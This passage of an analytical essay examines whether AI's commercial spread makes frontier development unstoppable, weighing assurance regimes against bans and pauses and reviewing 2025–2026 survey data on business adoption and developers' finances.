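# Is commercial AI adoption inevitable, and does that favour assurance over prohibition?

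## The argument from inevitability and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Many businesses and individuals now pay for it, and the companies that sell it are building more capable versions. Some researchers and politicians fear that these versions could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction, and want governments to ban their development, at least temporarily. Others would let development continue but require developers to show, with evidence, that each system is acceptably safe. Engineers call producing and checking this evidence *assurance*.

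People prefer assurance to a ban for many reasons. One of them has little to do with whether a ban would be a good thing. It is that AI is too useful and too profitable to stop, so a ban would fail, so governments had better put their effort into checking. In steps, this argument from inevitability runs:

1. AI is spreading fast because it is useful.
2. Whoever abstains from it loses to rivals.
3. So AI will grow in reach and ability whatever the rules say.
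4. Governments should not attempt a ban that cannot hold.
5. So governments should choose assurance.

Almost everything hangs on step 3, which is a forecast, and on the word "whatever" in it.

### Who makes the argument

The list joins up steps that different people have defended separately. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, comes closest to stating the whole argument. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be hard and risky to stop because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying to build it, and it lies on the path the field is already following. Stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. The paper proposes an international authority,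 modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, demand audits and restrict deployment.

That comes close to steps 3, 4 and 5. But the three founders excluded existing systems from the scheme and wanted companies to stay free to build systems below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. Their case hardly relies on how many businesses use chatbots. They also thought the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year, which is an odd suggestion if that growth will continue whatever the rules are.

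Robert B. Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, makes a similar forecast in *What do we want from AI?*. He thinks too many factors are in play for anyone to slow AI deployment much or for long, so he leaves aside calls for a pause and sets out 18 principles or goals for AI. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that stopping or pausing AI was "just not possible", citing rival states and the capital lined up against even mild proposals.

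Legislators have picked up the idea too. Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and identified "AI is inevitable" as one of three beliefs that industry witnesses kept voicing and senators kept repeating. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the genie was out of the bottle, since the algorithms are public and software can cross borders at the press of a button. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach sorted the testimony into themes and illustrated each with quotations, so the paper shows that the belief was common at the hearings but doesn't measure how many senators held it. Leach also noted a tension in the testimony of industry witnesses, who presented the technology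 as both unstoppable and so delicate that heavy regulation would stall it.

Writers on assurance mostly argue from premises other than inevitability. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of three workshops on self-directing machines, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) expect such machines to spread through defence, transport, health care and manufacturing. They argue that without assurance, development may cost too much, adoption may come late, or the machines may do catastrophic harm. The UK government, in its roadmap for AI assurance, likewise calls consumer trust crucial to widespread adoption. This is hard to reconcile with step 3, because if buyers hold back until they trust a system, its spread depends on their trust, which rules can affect.

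### The terms

*Commercial adoption* is the use of existing AI systems by paying businesses and the public. A law firm that buys a chatbot subscription to summarise contracts is adopting AI. *Frontier development* is training systems more capable than any that exist. When GPT-4 was the strongest model, building a stronger one was frontier development.

In *training*, a developer builds a model by running vast amounts of data through banks of chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until the outputs are good. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 before anyone could use it. *Inference* is running the finished model, which happens every time the law firm's chatbot answers a question. Much the same hardware can do both, which matters to anyone who hopes to police one and permit the other. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects that the resources needed to train one very powerful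 model could afterwards run millions of copies of it.

Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and allowing that use if the evidence suffices. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) assumes that no system is free of risk, so it judges a system by whether its known remaining risks fall within what policy and operators will tolerate. It also makes any approval depend on repeated checks, because both the system and its surroundings change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), for example, Amodei wants the United States to treat advanced AI roughly as it treats aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release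 of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

A *prohibition*, or ban, is a rule that forbids a use, a type of system or a kind of development, whatever evidence a developer offers. The European Union's AI Act already bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). Officials can say no under both a ban and Amodei's assurance scheme, but a better-tested model is approved only under assurance.

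A *pause* is a ban on some development for a limited time or until a stated event. The best-known proposal for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No pause followed, as Druzin and colleagues note.

### The jump from adoption to ability

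The argument is weak where it moves from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are about commercial adoption, but step 3 also covers frontier development, because it refers to both "reach" (how many people use AI) and "ability" (what the best system can do). The fact that millions of people use existing systems does not settle whether anyone will train a stronger one.

Commercial AI adoption could, in principle, continue without further advances in capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people keep current, safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Under such a treaty, a law firm could keep its chatbot. Whether states would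 sign the treaty or could enforce it is a hard question, but growth in chatbot subscriptions is not evidence against it.

The inference from use to further development may still be defensible. Money from customers helps to pay for the next round of training. Customers leave when a better model appears, so a developer that does not improve its own loses them. A state that sees what present systems do for its economy or its army will want stronger ones. These points are plausible, but they are separate claims about development rather than use, and some depend on the rules in dispute. If those rules prevented everyone from training a better model, no developer would lose customers to one.

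Step 4 has a smaller gap. "Cannot hold" could mean that a ban fails completely or only that some people break it. Governments keep many laws that some people break, and a ban like that could still slow frontier development a good deal.

Step 5 is odder, because if AI will grow whatever the rules are, it is unclear why developers would obey a rule that makes them submit to tests. A defender has to reply that developers would comply with assurance but evade a ban, because assurance restricts them less. This reply has some merit, since a tested product may be easier to sell. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* makes that case and predicts that assurance will increase adoption. Yet at a workshop the organisation describes, 52% of attendees named low demand for assurance as one of the biggest gaps, and the organisation attributes the low demand largely to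 a lack of market incentives. Commercial self-interest will therefore probably not produce much assurance, and governments would have to require it. A government that can block the release of a major model, as Amodei wants, already has part of the power that a ban would need. Amodei also accepts that governments may need harsher measures if the strongest systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

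### Four things "inevitable" can mean

A speaker who calls AI inevitable may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. We can call this unconditional inevitability. The usual comparison is with death. *The inevitability fetish*, a commentary by jodi7768 that is hostile to the whole idea, notes that people can postpone death but not prevent it, yet hardly anyone concludes that they should hurry it along. It argues that, with AI, "you can't stop it" is conflated with "you should not stop it" and "adopt it as fast as you can", though neither follows. If frontier development were unconditionally inevitable, a ban on it would be pointless. But to establish that, one would have to show that development would continue even if all the governments with the power to obstruct it tried to do so together.

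A weaker claim is that AI will keep growing unless many actors coordinate. Arguments about competition with rivals support only this claim. According to a report on how a pause might work, described in a text from Fudan University in Shanghai, a single laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind and achieves little for safety, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under effective verification. If this is right, it is a reason to distrust unilateral bans. It is a reason to distrust a joint ban only if one adds the political prediction that nobody will manage to agree on it.

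Eventual inevitability is the claim that some version of a technology will come sooner or later. This may well be true of very capable AI, but it is compatible with a ban that holds for thirty years. A government might think that delay well worth having, especially if researchers used it to learn how to make such systems safe.

The boldest claim is that AI will come at this speed and in this form. jodi7768 asks whether graphics cards for video games were bound to lead to advances in deep learning, the method behind present AI, and then to a drive to scale it up as fast as possible. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, offers the smartphone as a counterexample in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024). Phones and social media looked like a fact of life for fifteen years, until evidence of harm to teenagers emerged and school districts across the United States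 began to ban phones. The example is fair evidence that the form of adoption can change, but weaker evidence about frontier development, because the schools changed where children use phones and did nothing to stop companies from designing better ones.

Step 4 requires the growth of AI to be unconditionally inevitable, or very nearly so. Steps 1 and 2, which appeal to usefulness and rivalry, support at most the claim that AI will grow unless many actors coordinate. Anyone who confuses these two claims will think the argument is much stronger than it is.

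### Determinism and the completion conjecture

The more confident meanings of "inevitable" draw on an old idea called *technological determinism*, the view that physical limits and economic incentives, rather than choices, fix which technologies appear and roughly when. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes a strong form, in which technology develops by an internal logic and dictates social change. The paper accepts that physical and energy limits are real, that they will almost certainly constrain future AI, and that attention to them helps forecasters chart probable paths. But it objects that determinists understate how institutions, interests and individual people influence a technology's direction, and so overlook points at which it could have developed differently.

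A text can also suggest determinism through its style, without arguing for it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) is a close reading of two 2024 essays, one by Altman and one by Amodei, about the future AI will bring. Altman presents AI as the outcome of thousands of years of accumulating discovery. He writes that the method worked, rather than that some people bet on it and made it work, so the account leaves out their decision. Phrasing is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but it helps explain how readers come away with a sense of destiny that nobody has argued for.

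The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread worry about advanced AI, proposed a more careful claim related to determinism, the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. The conjecture makes no prediction about what happens if development does effectively stop.

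How much this helps the case for a ban is debatable. Read strictly, the condition is about research as a whole, and a ban on frontier AI would let the rest of science continue, so a determinist could reply that someone will reach the same capabilities another way. But the conjecture supports only eventual inevitability. It doesn't specify how quickly a technology will arrive, what form it will take or who will develop it first. Later in the same book, Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would make no sense if no one could influence the timing.

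Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that engineers mostly cannot settle the dispute over AI's future. (Mark Fisher is the Georgetown University political scientist, not the Edinburgh computer scientist.) They divide writers on the subject into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. The camps' underlying disagreements concern three questions: whether intelligence is possible outside biology and whether we could recognise it, over what period anyone can sensibly make predictions, and whether technology grows exponentially, steadily, or more and more slowly. Fisher and Severini conclude that people answer these questions largely from a view of how technology has developed through history, and that technical knowledge does not decide between these views.

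Their best illustration is a disagreement between two forecasters. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, taking off and then levelling out, but holds that each successor climbs more steeply than the last, so that progress as a whole is exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that many of these trends are themselves S-curves and that we are somewhere in the middle. At that point, an S-curve and an exponential look alike. Modis's approach has also produced poor forecasts. A curve fitted in 2005 put the eventual share of internet users at around 72%, but the American figure has since passed 90%. The study presents Bostrom as one of the more modest transformationalists. In 2009 he argued that a "posthuman" future depended on present trends continuing indefinitely and on superintelligence being feasible, and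 he thought both conditions likely but not certain.

Fisher and Severini reached their finding by reading influential texts and reconstructing their assumptions, which requires interpretation. Part of the dispute is also out of date. They gave considerable space to economists who doubted that AI would achieve much within ten years, but in 2026 Amodei reported that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. Observation can now largely settle whether AI is capable enough to matter, but not whether its further growth is unstoppable. A forecaster could have predicted every milestone correctly and still have no evidence about what would happen under a serious ban on frontier development, because no such ban has been in force.

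### An invented example: a 90% forecast and a ban that works

The distance between "this will probably happen" and "nothing could stop this" is easiest to see in numbers. The following figures are made up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments adopt a ban on frontier development. If they adopt it, there is a 20% chance that AI's abilities grow anyway. If they do not, the chance of growth is 98%. The overall chance of growth is then

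P(growth) = P(ban) × P(growth | ban) + P(no ban) × P(growth | no ban)

= 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.02 + 0.882 = 0.902.

A forecaster who knows that the ban would prevent growth four times out of five can still correctly say that growth is about 90% likely. The forecast is high because governments are unlikely to adopt the ban, not because the ban would fail.

Now imagine a different world in which a ban is useless, and growth has a 90.2% chance with or without it. The announced figure would still be 90%. A government choosing its rules needs to know which world it is in, but it can't tell from that figure. It should ask for P(growth | ban), the chance that AI grows even if the ban goes through. Market enthusiasm is poor evidence for that probability.

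The 10% is also partly a prediction of what legislators will do. Investors and journalists can estimate that from outside, but legislators help determine it. Blumenthal may have been quite accurate when he said that a pause was not going to happen, but he chaired the Senate's hearings on how to oversee AI, so he had some influence over the outcome. Although one senator cannot pass a law alone, a parliament that rejects a ban because parliaments are unlikely to pass one is reasoning in a circle.

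None of this makes the ban a good idea, because a rule can be effective and still be harmful. The example also gives no evidence about what the world would lose by going without more capable AI.

### How a forecast can help to bring itself about

The same invented numbers show how a prediction can make itself more likely to come true. Suppose legislators hear "90%", conclude that resistance is hopeless, and lose interest, so that the chance of a ban falls from 10% to 2%. The chance of growth becomes 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The forecasters then seem to have been too cautious, although the technology has not changed. Leach thinks something like this happened in the Senate hearings, where belief in inevitability led members to treat a pause as unattainable even though several of their witnesses had signed the letter asking for one. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues more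 broadly that stories with a fixed ending narrow the range of policies that people think worth discussing.

The claim that AI is inevitable can also help bring about its adoption by attracting investment. Frontier development needs chips, data and electricity long before the product exists, and investors pay for these more readily if they believe the product is certain to arrive. jodi7768 argues that technology companies therefore need to keep making the claim, because if they stopped, they would raise less money and the outcome would become less certain. Eisikovits warns that people who sell AI for a living gain when others think it necessary. This is a reason to check their forecast carefully, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

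Belief in inevitability also influences competitors. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that so much was at stake in building superintelligent machines first that people would stop at nothing to do it. Fisher and Severini reverse this reasoning. If advanced AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Even concern about safety can lead a company to join the race. Anthropic explains its decision to build such systems by reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded laboratories at the frontier. Each laboratory that joins for this reason adds another competitor to the race that the others cite.

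In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom both false and self-fulfilling. A little earlier in the essay, he describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", but he doesn't raise the worry that this belief could also be self-fulfilling.

Nobody knows how strong the effect is. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". The remark is hard to deny, but it does not measure the effect. The effect could also run the other way. A confident prediction that machines will soon outdo people at everything may frighten voters into demanding a ban they would not otherwise have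 considered.

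## How fast businesses and people are taking up AI

Step 1 of the argument is that AI is spreading fast because it is useful. Estimates from late 2025 and 2026 of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers count different things.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis, tabulates the answers. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, checks how many of its customers paid for an AI product each month, and its lead economist gives the latest result in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The consultancy McKinsey surveys people around the world about the organisations they work for, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken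 and Chui, 2026) reports the answers. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* covers a quarterly survey of American workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares several American surveys, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives.

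| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US businesses with employees that used AI in the last two weeks | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| FRED Blog | US workers who used generative AI for work in the last week | April to June 2026 | 39.2% |
| Kharazian | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
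| Allen, from the Atlanta survey | US workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI somewhere | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

### Why the figures differ

The share of firms that use AI can be much lower than the share of workers employed by those firms, because large firms employ most people. Allen reports that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce. If a town has nine two-person shops and a hospital with 182 employees, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of the town's employers have adopted AI but they employ 91% of its workers.

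Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree, but the Census Bureau's own researchers give some grounds for doubt. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The Atlanta survey, which uses the same kind of weighting, found 78% at about the same time. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

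Other factors must account for much of the rest, and Allen suggests three. The Census Bureau originally designed its questions to capture substantial use, and some businesses may still read them that way. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI to become more efficient. The Census question covers just two weeks, so it can miss a firm that uses AI once a month.

More than half of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports this as the share of all businesses, but the Census Bureau finds that only about a quarter of American businesses use AI at all, paid or free. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, an investor's guide to these numbers, adds that a payment does not prove use, because a company can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open. Ramp's data also exclude free tools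 and anything that a customer buys through another payment system.

McKinsey's survey has the highest figure but is the least representative of ordinary businesses. Benaich notes that 36% of its 1,719 respondents in 97 countries worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The Census survey is the best guide to how many businesses use AI, at least in the United States.

### How fast use is growing

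In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function, so growth can't be measured by comparing results from before and after the change. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share of businesses using AI under the old definition rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Nathan Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, explains the difference between the definitions with two firms, one that needs AI to make what its customers pay for and one that has only automated its customer service. Both firms meet the new definition, but only the first clearly met the old one.

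The measured rate of AI use jumped to about 18%. According to Allen, the rate rose at the changeover by 159% for manufacturers and by 47% for professional firms such as law and accounting practices. Joining the two halves of the series would falsely show a sudden surge in AI use.

Adoption has grown faster over time under the new question. Kent Applied gives 17.3% for the first survey, in mid-November 2025, 19.5% for early May 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The figure rose about two points in the first five and a half months and five points in the next five. The bureau reworded the question again in October, after the federal government renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

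Large businesses are well ahead of smaller ones in using AI. The programmer Simon Willison averaged the six most recent surveys to smooth out chance variation. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), he reports that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by early October, up from around 30% in February. The figure was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9% for those with 50 to 99, and between 21% and 24% for every smaller group, though businesses with one to four employees used AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen.

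A year earlier, the same data had seemed to show adoption slowing. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management that appeared to show adoption by large firms falling. Two months later, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put adoption among its customers at 45%, unchanged from the previous month, and raised the question of whether a bubble was bursting. Ramp's figure has since risen by almost twelve points, though changes to its method may account for part of the rise. Neither slowdown lasted, which is a reason not to conclude much from a few months of rising or falling adoption.

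Businesses have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared the AI use firms told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

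### Comparison with computers, and between countries

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with that of the personal computer and the internet, measuring each from its first mass-market product. Workers took up generative AI for their jobs as fast as they had taken up the personal computer. Counting use at home as well, generative AI spread faster than either older technology. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the previous week has continued to rise, from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

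The comparison somewhat favours AI, because a family that wanted a computer in the 1980s had to spend a lot of money on one, whereas anyone with a phone and a browser can try a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that most of these tools are still free or nearly free to consumers. Fast adoption of something free is weaker evidence of usefulness than fast adoption of something expensive. The report also has better evidence. It estimates that American consumers' surplus from generative AI, meaning what the tools are worth to them beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion twelve months earlier.

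Adoption also varies widely by country. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a summary of research by Bick, Blandin, Deming and others, compares workers in the United States with those in six European countries in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% used AI for their jobs, against 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy. AI use took up 5.2% of all American working hours, more than three times the share in Germany, France or Italy. A separate survey of firms in 32 European countries found that more than 35% used AI in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, but under 10% did in Poland, Greece and Romania. The countries that started early have mostly pulled further ahead since 2023.

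All of these countries have access to much the same chatbots, so something other than the technology must explain why some adopt AI faster. Wealth is one likely factor, since richer countries adopt more, and management is probably another. In their American surveys, Bick and colleagues found that an employer's attitude and policies play an important part in whether workers use AI. These influences are a difficulty for strict technological determinism, but the evidence concerns only the timing of adoption, since Italy may reach American levels a few years later.

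### How deeply businesses use it

A firm counts as an AI adopter whether it used a chatbot to edit one email last week or has rebuilt its operations around AI. Surveys of how extensively firms use AI suggest that most adopters are closer to the first case.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. More than 90% said AI had not changed how many people their firm employed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

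Those three years began around the launch of ChatGPT, when few firms were using generative AI and the models were much weaker, so a small average effect isn't surprising. The survey also came before the faster growth of mid-2026. According to newer figures from the FRED Blog, American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours by the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. They estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%. Averaged over all workers, that is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. People are not very good at estimating such things, but use and time saved are both clearly rising.

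In a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues in May and June 2026, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. But only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. One in five said AI's running costs had limited their use of it. About twice as many respondents forecast staff cuts last year as report them now.

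One plausible reason saved time has not turned into profit is that most firms have adopted AI without changing much else. Tabarrok summarises the answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms using AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it, and only 15% had built new workflows. Among those using generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and emails as a main use, and 13% named coding. Overall, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment.

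A smaller survey suggests what holds firms back. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed businesses in its part of the Midwest and South. Its *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that 34% had a small share of employees using AI regularly, 25% were only testing it and 11% had not adopted it. The most common reasons given by firms with little or no AI were a lack of skills, data or technical systems (38%) and the view that the tools were not yet useful to them (34%). But one law firm in the survey estimated that AI saved each of its lawyers two to three hours a week.

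One piece of evidence for a larger effect comes from *Mind the Gap*, which reports that American industries with more AI use have grown more productive relative to their own earlier trends. An industry with ten percentage points more adoption gained an extra 2.9 points of productivity growth between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. The St. Louis Fed economists warn that this does not prove cause, since industries that were already speeding up may have bought more AI. That explanation should be taken seriously because so few executives noticed any effect at their own firms.

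The claim that AI spreads because it is useful holds up fairly well for individuals, but for companies it rests more on expected benefits than on benefits they can find in their accounts.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for this pattern. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but organisations take years or decades to change because they have to redesign jobs, retrain people and satisfy regulators. They move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

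Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory to suit electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so they do not use the term to mean that AI is unimportant. They also object to comparing generative AI with the personal computer, because they say the comparison ignores the price of a computer and how few hours people spend using AI.

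The Census finding that most adopters have changed nothing fits this account well, though the speed of some recent changes fits it less well. Kharazian found that customer service's share of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. That is a quick change for a function that deals directly with the public, but the data cover only Ramp's customers, who are keener on AI than most firms.

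A more serious problem with applying the theory to frontier development is that AI developers can use their own models at once, without waiting for hospitals or factories. AI has also spread furthest in software work. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign. Amodei reported that AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. If they speed up research there as well, the frontier could advance quickly while the average business is still using AI for emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world, which limits how far a model can get inside a laboratory. That may be right about many practical skills, but it is less convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

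Slow diffusion would weaken step 1, but it would not justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves prefer policies that help society withstand accidents and misuse over attempts to restrict who can have the technology. They think slow adoption gives people time to adapt.

### How adoption pays for frontier development

A law firm's chatbot subscription helps pay for stronger models, both by adding revenue and by giving investors a reason to expect more later. A developer has to pay to train a model before selling it, so expected revenue matters at least as much as revenue already earned.

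The accounts of the largest developers show how much they depend on expectations. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of it from businesses, and still made enormous losses. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but the company lost $42 billion that year, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. An accounting charge made up $34 billion of that, leaving an underlying loss of about $8 billion. Anthropic's dependence on expectations is clearer from its commitment to spend $518 billion on computing, most of which it cannot cancel. In October, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion against that revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, observes that the company's business and its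 commitments are both growing rapidly.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet earn enough from customers to cover the cost of frontier AI. Investors and lenders make up the difference because they expect customers to pay much more in future, but they could change their minds. Rike and Buchanan report that an OpenAI funding round in late 2026 fell well short of its $30 billion target. Google, by contrast, can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending in 2025 at more than $150 billion.

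The number of businesses that use AI has little to do with AI developers' finances. Among Ramp's customers, Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spends $16.32. If every small shop in the United States bought a chatbot subscription, the Census figure would rise sharply but the developers' finances would improve only modestly. The developers would be in serious trouble if a few thousand software companies halved their spending, yet the Census figure would stay the same because those companies would still be using AI.

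That spending is still growing, but less reliably than before. In August 2026 the top 1% cut their spending per employee by 9.7%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, perhaps because many engineers were on holiday. Their spending recovered by October. The price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by the time of that report. Falling prices help adoption, but a developer earns more only if customers' use grows enough to make up for the lower price.

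*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) covers a wider sample of businesses, nearly 20,000 AI companies that take payments through Stripe. Their combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026. Over the last 13 weeks of that period it grew at an annual rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier. That is still high for most industries, but it would be a problem for a company that signed contracts expecting 140%.

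The supply of electricity also limits AI's growth. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' power use worldwide to roughly double by 2030, and slow grid connections could delay some of the projects that developers are counting on. Data centres face political opposition too. Rike and Buchanan interpret the US midterm elections of November 2026 as a victory for opponents of AI data centres. These limits are more likely to slow frontier development than to end it, and developers can build elsewhere. But people who vote against a local data centre are also making a decision about AI's growth, and step 3 of the argument assumes that no rule can affect that growth.

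### Whether use depends on stronger models

People and businesses will almost certainly keep using AI. Three quarters of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected their firms to be using it within three years, and businesses' recent forecasts of their own use have been accurate. Prices are also falling. Reversing this would take something drastic, such as a ban on existing systems.

It is harder to tell whether use would keep growing if nobody trained a better model. When adoption among its customers stalled in late 2025, Ramp suggested that a leap in what models could do had caused the earlier rise, and that the effect had worn off. If so, commercial adoption depends partly on frontier development, and a ban on stronger models would eventually slow the spread of AI. But existing models still seem to have plenty of room to spread. By late summer 2026, businesses were telling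 Ramp that they had made cheaper, standard models the default for their staff because those models worked well enough. Kharazian expects customer service to rely largely on such models too.

Developers nevertheless have good reason to want stronger models. Ramp's customers spent 69.5% of their AI money on the most capable models in October, so having the best model still pays. Under a ban, developers' ability to pursue stronger models would depend partly on what investors believed. Investors who expected the ban to hold would have little reason to fund training runs that could never lead to a product. If they expected it to collapse within a year, they might keep paying for chips and power stations in the meantime. Surveys of how many firms use chatbots can't show which of these investors would expect.

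## Whether very useful technologies can be held back

Developers, customers and investors have reasons to want stronger AI. But objections from governments, scientists or voters have stopped other technologies that people badly wanted, or delayed them by decades, so anyone who thinks AI will be an exception has to explain why.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the strongest explanation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their essay is about AI that replaces workers outright. If the argument works, it should also apply to superintelligence, which could do that and more.

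They argue that people find each technology soon after it becomes possible, often in several places at once, and that societies with no contact develop much the same tools. Governments can hold a technology back only if something else works nearly as well, or if the benefits are slow to arrive. AI that could do any job would have no substitute, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. So somebody will build it, and bans can only delay it.

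### Simultaneous inventions and isolated societies

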